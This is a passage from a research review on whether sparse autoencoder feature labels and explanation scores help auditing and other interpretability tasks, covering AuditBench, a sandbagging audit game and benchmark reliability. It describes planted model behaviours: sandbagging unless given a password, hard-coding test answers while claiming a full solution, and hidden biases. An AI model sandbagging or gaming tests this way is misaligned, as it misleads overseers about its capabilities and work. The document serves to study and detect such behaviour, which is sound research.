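The agent received a filtered set of feature labels instead of browsing the dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 general prompts, such as a question about what it would reveal in debug mode, and took the labels of the 50 most active features at every token. With 40 tokens per prompt, this would give 100,000 labels, far too many for the agent to use, so Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered them in two stages.

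In the first stage, the system discarded features whose labels described low-level matters such as syntax. In the second, it scored how well the labels at each token formed a coherent theme and dropped every token below 0.4. The researchers chose this threshold by testing which value left the most useful evidence on 12 of the targets. Lower values let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

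Neither stage checks whether a label is accurate, so a wrong label can survive if it fits with its neighbours, and an accurate label that names the hidden behaviour can disappear if the other features active at that token are unrelated to it. The labels came from Goodfire, a company that had trained its SAE on the original Llama model, so they describe what the features responded to before anyone planted a behaviour. Researchers commonly reuse an SAE this way when two models differ by only a little training, but if a feature changed during that training, its label could be out of date.

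### Two cases with accurate labels

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one target on which labels helped and one on which they did not.

| | Scepticism about AI regulation | Hard-coded test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Expresses doubts about regulating AI when the user brings up specific legislation | Given an impossible programming problem, writes code that contains the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution |
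| What the labels described | AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems | "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" |
| What the agent did next | Asked about AI policy until the target showed a bias against regulating AI in particular | Asked general questions about puzzles and coding |
| Result | Found in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without labels | The labels did not lead to detection |

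Both sets of labels pointed to the right subject, but knowing the subject helped more in one case than in the other. An agent that asks about AI legislation will see the target's scepticism. But the target hard-codes only when a programming problem cannot be solved, so an agent that asks for help with an ordinary one will get an ordinary solution. A label about input and output formats gives the agent no reason to try an unsolvable problem. The label could have a detection score of 1 and still omit this condition, since a feature for the format of programming problems would be active on both solvable and unsolvable ones.

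The improvement from 1 successful run to 8 is unlikely to be luck. If labels made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.5% of the time. But the researchers picked this example from 56 targets, and it was one of the 12 on which they had tuned the coherence filter. The example shows that labels can help an audit, but it is a poor guide to how often they will. Three other tools did better on the same target. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools with varied prompts led to success in 15 each.

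### Why good evidence does not become a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations. One is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of runs, agents that could give the target raw text to continue never did so. When they could choose the first words of the target's answer, they often chose words it would probably have written anyway. The versions with varied prompts work better largely because a second model makes these choices. This explanation seems less relevant to labels, because the agent gets the whole filtered list from one call and has no settings to choose.

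Tools can also distract auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Targets steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar problem in the hidden-objective game. Agents did better when they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, because agents with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

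The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place. The hard-coding case is the paper's example for labels, but text can have the same problem. One target becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

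A simple model shows how a tool can contain good evidence and have no overall benefit. Let $b$ be the success rate without the tool and $e$ the chance that, in a run that would otherwise fail, the tool's output contains usable evidence. Let $u$ be the chance that the agent turns this evidence into the right guess, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that the tool spoils by distraction. The new success rate is

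$$b(1-d)+(1-b)\,e\,u$$

AuditBench's baseline success rate is $b=0.355$. If the labels contain usable evidence half the time ($e=0.5$), the agent uses that evidence a fifth of the time ($u=0.2$), and distraction spoils a tenth of the runs that would otherwise succeed, success rises slightly, to 38.4%. If distraction spoils a fifth of those runs, success falls to 34.9%. Doubling $e$ or doubling $u$ would raise success by the same amount. Higher explanation scores could raise $e$ if inaccurate labels were hiding the evidence. They would raise $u$ less, since it depends on the agent and on how much a correct label reveals.

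### Cheap tests of a tool

At 25,000 tokens a run, one AuditBench setting requires more than 22 million tokens of agent output, too much to repeat for every change to a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore developed their tools using two static tests, which don't involve an investigating agent. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses, which the researchers grade in the same way as the agent's. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the planted behaviour and judges each piece of output separately. It answers yes if the output practically reveals the behaviour, or points to the right area closely enough that further investigation would probably uncover it. A target counts as a success if at least 10% of the outputs get a yes.

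For SAEs, each output in the static tests is the filtered list of labels at one token. Both tests use a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent in the full audit gets labels from 50 prompts, so the evidence differs somewhat.

Both static tests are closer to an audit than an explanation score is, because they depend on what the labels reveal about the hidden behaviour. Even so, tools that did well on them often failed to help the agent. A judge that already knows about the hard-coding could reasonably accept the label about programming formats as pointing to the right area, although agents that saw the label did not find the behaviour. The first test avoids this hindsight because the model has to propose the behaviour itself. But it still leaves out the agent's follow-up questions, which could confirm a hunch or lead the agent to pursue a false one.

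### Labels in the sandbagging audit

A model sandbags if it conceals how capable it is during an evaluation. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on certain tests unless given a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

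The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers tested whether SAEs would have helped. They used Goodfire's SAE, which has 65,536 features. They could apply it only to Cedar and Oak, which are both versions of the Llama model it was trained on. They ranked features by how strongly and how often each one was active on the evaluations and on a set of ordinary requests, then read the labels of the highest-ranked ones.

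Some of the top labels looked suspicious because they described programming errors, hedging and refusals. These labels tended to appear more on Cedar and Oak than on the original Llama, whose top labels more often described step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and logic. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes or withholding something.

Results for feature 17006, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", were less encouraging. Its activity rose more from ordinary requests to evaluations in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password, but mainly because its activity on ordinary requests was unusually low in Cedar. For example, its activity might be 3.0 on both kinds of text in the original model, but 2.0 on ordinary requests and 2.8 on evaluations in Cedar. Cedar would then show a rise of 0.8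 and the original none, even though the feature was less active in Cedar on both. The feature was also not on the list of top features, and its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging on each test.

The blue team could not have made this comparison anyway, because it had neither the original model nor the password. OpenAI also cautions that comparing features between models requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and that the features that differ most may not cause the behaviour.

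The most serious problem came from the original Llama, which was not sandbagging. Its top feature on the evaluations was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not openly refused anything. The feature was not among the top 20 on ordinary requests, so it appeared to be specific to being tested. An auditor who saw this label on an unfamiliar model could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

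### Why the researchers disagree

Taylor and colleagues write that they are "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been to the blue team. They do not set out the two positions, but their evidence gives reasons for each. In favour of SAEs, the suspicious labels were near the top of a list that the blue team could have produced without access to any other version of the models. However, an equally suspicious label appeared for the original model, and the researchers read all the labels knowing which models had hidden behaviour.

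How much a suspicious label should worry an auditor depends on how often such labels appear on innocent models:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{sandbagging})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{benign})}$$

Suppose an auditor gives a model a 40% chance of sandbagging, and 80% of sandbagging models have a suspicious label near the top of the list. Finding such a label raises the probability of sandbagging to 84% if 10% of benign models also have one, but only to 47% if 60% do. The game required at least 90% confidence in each sandbagging model, so even 84% would have been too low without other evidence. The researchers could not estimate how many benign models would have such a label, because the SAE did not fit any of the three benign models in the game. The only available evidence comes from the original Llama, so people can reasonably disagree about whether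 10% or 60% is more realistic.

Taylor and colleagues suggest ablating the suspicious features or steering with them to see whether performance changes. This would be stronger evidence than a label but would not fully establish how the model sandbags. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates why with three values in a model's activations. The first differs between two inputs, but later layers don't use it. The second could change the output but is zero on both inputs. The third makes the outputs differ.

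Suppose the first two numbers are $(-1,0)$ on one input and $(1,0)$ on the other, and a researcher copies the activity along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the second input to the first. The first input's numbers become $(0,1)$. The output changes because the edit raised the second number from 0 to 1, although the model was not using that direction on either input. Similarly, strengthening a feature with a label about errors might make a model fail tests, even if the feature plays no part in the model's own sandbagging.

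### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find in a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while faults that arise on their own could be more diffuse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour no one had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had a model flag anything unexpected, such as a strange coding error. An agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

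The results of these experiments serve as the correct answers in a test of interpretability tools. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. For example, would Gemma stop making a coding error if someone renamed a function's misleading parameters? According to the full version of *Would This Change Your Answer?*, each call to the SAE tool lets the agent pick up to 32 tokens and see the labels of the 15 most active features at each, for up to 480 labels. The agent can make five calls.

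The labels did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not help either, and the result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

Inaccurate output was only part of the reason. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the conversation already. It needed to know whether one caused the other, and that information was almost never in the outputs. A label written to match the texts that activate a feature tends to repeat their content, so making it more accurate adds little for someone who can already read the text.

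These behaviours were mostly simple and easy to observe, and anyone could learn the answer by running the edited prompt. Labels might add more when a model internally processes information that does not appear in its output. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for that purpose, but say their results neither support it nor rule it out.

### What the games leave open about scores

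None of these studies varied the labels' explanation scores while keeping the features and the investigator the same. AuditBench compared agents that had labels with agents that had none. The hidden-objective game compared SAEs trained on different data, which changed the features as well as the labels. The sandbagging audit used one set of labels and no blinded investigator. The weak results for SAEs could therefore come from inaccurate labels, missing features, the filtering, or an agent that makes poor use of what it reads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how a tool presents its evidence to matter less as agents improve, and they used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then.

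Giving the same agent better and worse labels for the same features would distinguish between these explanations, but detecting a modest effect would take many runs. With 16 runs per setting on one target and success rates near 50%, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Over all 896 runs, the standard error is a little over two points if the runs are independent. A three-point improvement from better labels could therefore go unnoticed even in an experiment the size of AuditBench.

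## Testing usefulness directly, and the case for keeping scores

Almost no studies of the other tasks have compared better labels with worse ones either. Some researchers conclude that interpretability methods should be tested on practical tasks from the start. But task results can be noisy and hard to interpret, and explanation scores have advantages that tasks cannot easily match.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

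The argument for practical tests predates SAEs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three kinds.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simpler task | People predict a model's output from an explanation |
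| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers compute a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses |

Explanation scores are functionally grounded. Detection looks much like the human-grounded task of predicting an output, except that a model does the predicting.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, and acceptable while a method is still immature. Explanation scores have had little validation of this kind. In the Paulo study, for instance, people rated labels but did not use them for any task.

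Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table to learn which measures can stand in for which tasks. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell the method's performance on that task. Researchers could then look for factors that predict which methods suit which tasks. Even a few rows for feature labels might show, for example, that detection scores predict success at sorting text but not at steering. The obstacle is that every cell requires an experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing machine-made explanations with ones that people write for each other, which would indicate how much a good label could help.

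### Judging methods by interventions and decisions

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) proposed judging interpretability methods by whether people can use them to change what a model writes. Their main measure, the intervention success rate, is how often strengthening a feature brings the expected content into the output. They also measured how much coherence the text loses. Their 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that almost any topic could fit. They compared methods using edits of equal size.

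The logit lens generally did better than SAEs on simple topics. Interventions of all kinds often made the text less coherent, and they did worse than prompting the model. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that frequent labelling errors partly explain the SAEs' weak results.

If they are right, the test measures the quality of the features and the labels together. Suppose a feature's label is "references to Paris", but strengthening the feature produces text about cathedrals in general. The test counts this as a failure, although correcting the label would make it a success without any change to the feature. The logit lens avoids this problem because each of its features is a single token in the vocabulary and needs no label. Simple, concrete topics also suit the logit lens because it promotes particular words. The test fairly evaluates SAEs with the labels people actually have, but it reveals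 little about the features or the labels separately.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions that people would not have made without it. They also want interpretability methods compared with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, and describe comparing them only with each other as "grading on a curve". The right baseline depends on the user. Someone deciding whether to use labels at all needs a comparison with ordinary methods, while someone who already relies on a dictionary may only need to know whether better labels are worth getting.

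Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a research team making a similar change, from trying to reverse-engineer models to doing work that the team can check on safety-related tasks.

### What SAEBench found

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures and concluded that gains on proxy measures do not reliably improve practical performance. These proxies are mainly sparsity and accurate reconstruction, the two things that SAE training rewards, rather than explanation scores. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, which learn coarse and fine features together, reconstruct the model's activity slightly less well than some other designs but separate concepts better. The explanation score is one of the eight measures that the paper recommends considering alongside those proxies.

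As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, explanation scores generally rose, but for most designs absorption became more common and scores for spurious correlation removal fell. The latter test is SAEBench's automated version of SHIFT, and it ablates a set number of features.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that features split as dictionaries grow. If a feature for sport splits into features for tennis, rowing and so on, each new feature is easier to describe, but someone who wants to remove sport has to find them all. Average explanation scores could therefore rise while the dictionary becomes less convenient for removing a concept.

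### Task benchmarks also need testing

The evidence on spurious correlation removal is weaker than it first appeared. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any variation in the results was noise. If the five results have a standard deviation of $s$, two single runs on different SAEs have to differ by at least

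$$2.776\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | What it measures | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | How often a model that reads the label classifies texts correctly | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 113 datasets | Accuracy of a classifier that uses five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
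| RAVEL, cause | Whether an edit changes a chosen fact, such as which country Paris is in | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | How far ablation removes a cue | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | The same | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether ablation harms one classifier and spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

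The explanation score is one of the less noisy measures. Spurious correlation removal is noisier and, more fundamentally, can give better dictionaries lower scores. Chanin tested it on synthetic data with known features. At the standard setting of ten features, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features ablated, the scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely a dictionary matched the true features, and on a real language model they fell during training. Chanin recommends no longer using the test.

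This undermines the evidence that larger dictionaries are worse for removing cues, but not the evidence on absorption, which Chanin did not audit. It also shows that a test can resemble a practical task and still be a poor measure. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, spurious correlation removal is also functionally grounded, because it involves no one trying to repair a classifier they need.

Low noise doesn't show that explanation scores are valid either. Chanin could not check them against the true features, because the synthetic data contain no text for a label to describe. In another test, on four variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and the explanation score was not one of them. Two of the seven were versions of the probing test with 113 datasets, while spurious correlation removal uses only two datasets. Using more datasets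 may therefore reduce the noise in task benchmarks.

### The advantages of scores

Scores are cheap enough to compute for a whole dictionary. Detection scoring costs about 0.6 cents per feature, while testing one tool on AuditBench takes hundreds of agent runs.

Explanation scores can also cover features that no task tests. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with known answers examine only a fraction of each SAE's features, because researchers have reliable answers for only a few concepts. Explanation scores don't require known answers. This matters most in auditing, where the important feature may be one that nobody thought to build a test for.

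An explanation score also isn't tied to a particular task. In SAEBench, sparser dictionaries tended to have better labels, while denser ones did better on RAVEL, and the researchers argue against combining the measures into one number. Chanin found that different measures ranked very different SAEs in moderately similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of similar SAEs were almost unrelated (0.08). A group that publishes a dictionary doesn't know what its users will want to do, and optimising the labels for one task could make them worse for another. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a related case for research without an immediate use. In Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which interpretability techniques will lead to useful findings.

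Scores can also help locate a fault. An audit can fail for reasons other than bad labels, and the judge may have marked a correct answer wrong. An explanation score involves neither the agent nor the task. However, as *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out, a low score may reflect a fault in either the label or the feature. Its system therefore presents an expert with labels from three explainers and three scores for each label. The expert decides whether the labels have missed a clear pattern, such as a shared suffix, or whether the texts have no common pattern. Rewriting the label would help only in the first case. Three experts used the system to diagnose a dictionary of 16,384 features, judging some by hand and using a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest.

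These are good reasons to keep computing scores, but none of them shows that a higher score makes a label more useful. Much of the evidence on that question consists of weak correlations, which are hard to interpret when the measurements are noisy.

### How noise can hide a real link

A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not chance. If the errors in the score and in the task measure are random and independent of each other, they add to the spread of both measures but not to the relationship between them. The observed correlation is then

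$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}}\,\rho_{\text{task}}}$$

where the two $\rho$ are the reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.6 and both reliabilities at 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.3. The score would seem to account for 9% of the variation in usefulness, when the true figure is 36%.

For single features, the reliability of explanation scores can be much lower than 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly and measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the variance between features divided by the total variance. Detection was their most stable score overall. When only the wording of the label changed, its reliability was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in another. When the random draw of activating texts changed, it was 0.18 and 0.07. At those two lower reliabilities, if the task measure had a reliability of 0.5,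 a true correlation of 0.6 between the score and the task measure would appear as 0.18 or 0.11.

Repeating the test helps. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent draws has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Twenty draws would raise 0.18 to 0.81 and cost about 12 cents per feature. Scores have a practical advantage over tasks here, since few researchers could afford to repeat an audit twenty times.

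Noise weakens results most in studies that relate one feature's score to the same feature's performance. It probably matters less for comparisons of whole dictionaries, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, because averaging over many features cancels much of it. It also can't easily explain why better prompts raised activity scores but not faithfulness in the FADE experiments, because those experiments compared averages over groups of labels.

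Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the result is often too uncertain to use. Suppose a study of 100 features finds a correlation of 0.1, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.29. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.33, with an interval from about −0.3 to nearly 1. Errors that the two measures share can also make the correlation look stronger than it is. For example, if the same model scores the labels and judges the task, labels that suit that model may do well on both.

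### High scores without the label

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than the label. On fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, Chen found that a rule that ignores the label and only counts marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels. The rule works because inactive texts have more marked tokens than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. It requires the number of marked tokens that inactive texts get, but a version without this information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

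The two language models that Chen checked did not seem to use the count, so their scores may still reflect the labels. But a high score is poor evidence that a label is good when a simple counting rule can beat it. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the same clue would be present every time.

Better test texts can remove the clue. Chen also cut passages from ordinary text at random points and had a model simulate the features' activity on them. The model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 on average when it read the real labels and at 0.013 when it read labels shuffled among features. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong.

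### Do more correct explanations help people?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more correct, using heatmaps rather than feature labels. In the experiment, 200 people saw line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line had an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to show them where to look.

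The researchers varied how much of the highlighted region overlapped the part of the graph that mattered. Each participant saw explanations at only one level of correctness. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more without feedback. They then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Correct predictions | Standard deviation | Described the pattern correctly |
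|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop helping below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

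The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but scores in the fully correct group varied much more than that. They would have needed about 125 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.6 points, the size they observed.

Results also varied widely between people. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than guessing. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the two groups with the least correct explanations, 40% and 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Asking users whether labels help is therefore a weak substitute for measuring what they can do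 with them.

A heatmap shows where to look in one example, while a label describes what a feature responds to across many texts, so the numbers for heatmaps don't apply to labels. But if labels also have a threshold, raising a score from 0.60 to 0.65 might not make a label any more useful, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 might help a great deal. An experiment that compared only two nearby scores could easily miss the effect.

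### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Every group in that study had explanations, so it could not measure how much they helped compared with having none. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, included this baseline. In their experiment, GPT-5-mini sees a question about a passage and another model's answer to it, then predicts the same model's answer to a second question. It does this once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The gain is

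$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions and three answering models. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the evidence as more fluent prose, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, so a fluent explanation can be of little use.

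Even a large gain does not prove that an explanation reveals how the particular model works. Reasoning written by Llama improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of its benefit therefore came from information about the passage and questions that applied to all the models. Feature labels could help in the same way, by summarising a text that the investigator finds hard to read. A fair test needs a control, such as a short description of the text by a model that has not seen any feature's activity.

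### The missing experiment

Li and colleagues' experiment with damaged summaries is the closest to what researchers need, but it did not compare ordinary labels with slightly better ones. A direct test would keep everything except the labels the same:

1. Choose features that matter for the task before looking at any scores.
2. Have several explainers write about twenty labels for each feature. Score every label on natural texts, averaging over many draws.
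3. Keep one low-scoring, one middling and one high-scoring label of similar length for each feature, and score them again on new texts.
4. Give the same investigator no labels, labels shuffled among the features, or one of the three sets of real labels. Keep the instructions and the budget the same.
5. Repeat this on several tasks with known answers, and have someone other than the scorer model judge the results.

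The second round of scoring is necessary because the highest of twenty noisy scores is partly luck. If only a fifth of the variation in scores among a feature's labels reflects real differences in quality, a gap of 0.20 in the first round will shrink to about 0.04 on new texts, and the experiment will compare labels of nearly equal quality. Choosing features from across the whole range of scores would also avoid the narrow range that weakened the correlation in the GPT-2 XL study.

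| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| High-scoring and low-scoring labels | Raising the score makes labels more useful |
| Low-scoring and shuffled labels | Even poor labels contain useful information |
| Shuffled labels and no labels | Wrong labels mislead the investigator, or simply having labels changes how it works |
| High-scoring labels and no labels | The labels are worth having for this task |

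The tasks could be sorting texts, choosing features to steer with, removing a cue from a classifier and finding a planted behaviour. The steering task would take fairly little work, because researchers could generate and rate the steered texts once for each feature and reuse them in every condition. Only the investigator's choice of feature would differ between conditions. In an audit, an agent reads hundreds of labels in one session, so all of them should come from the same set.

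Auditing would need the largest sample. Better labels will probably help on some target models and not on others, so testing one target many times is not enough. Let $J$ be the number of targets, $m$ the number of runs on each target in each condition, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the labels' true effect across targets. If success rates are between 40% and 50%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about

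$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{0.49}{Jm}}$$

Suppose the effect varies by 20 percentage points from target to target ($\tau=0.2$), and the researchers do 16 runs per target. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, they would need these numbers:

| True difference | Targets | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 14 | 224 |
| 10 points | 56 | 896 |
| 5 points | 222 | 3,552 |

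The middle row matches the size of AuditBench, whose 56 models share 14 behaviours and so may count as fewer than 56 independent targets. With five conditions and 25,000 tokens per run, this version would take about 112 million tokens of agent output. More runs on the same targets would help only up to a point, because detecting a difference of 10 points would require at least 32 targets even with unlimited runs. The value of $\tau$ is a guess, and a small pilot study should estimate it first.

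An experiment with people would need a separate group for each condition, because each person can do a search only once. If results varied as much as in the heatmap study, an experiment with 125 people in each of five groups could detect a difference of about 7 points. At the £3 that Baer and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost about £1,900. Skilled auditors would cost far more, so it would make sense to start with a task that anyone can learn in a few minutes.

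The researchers should also decide in advance how small a benefit would count as negligible, as Baer and colleagues did. If high-scoring labels improved audits by an estimated 2 points across 56 targets, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 9. That would rule out a 10-point benefit but not a 5-point one.
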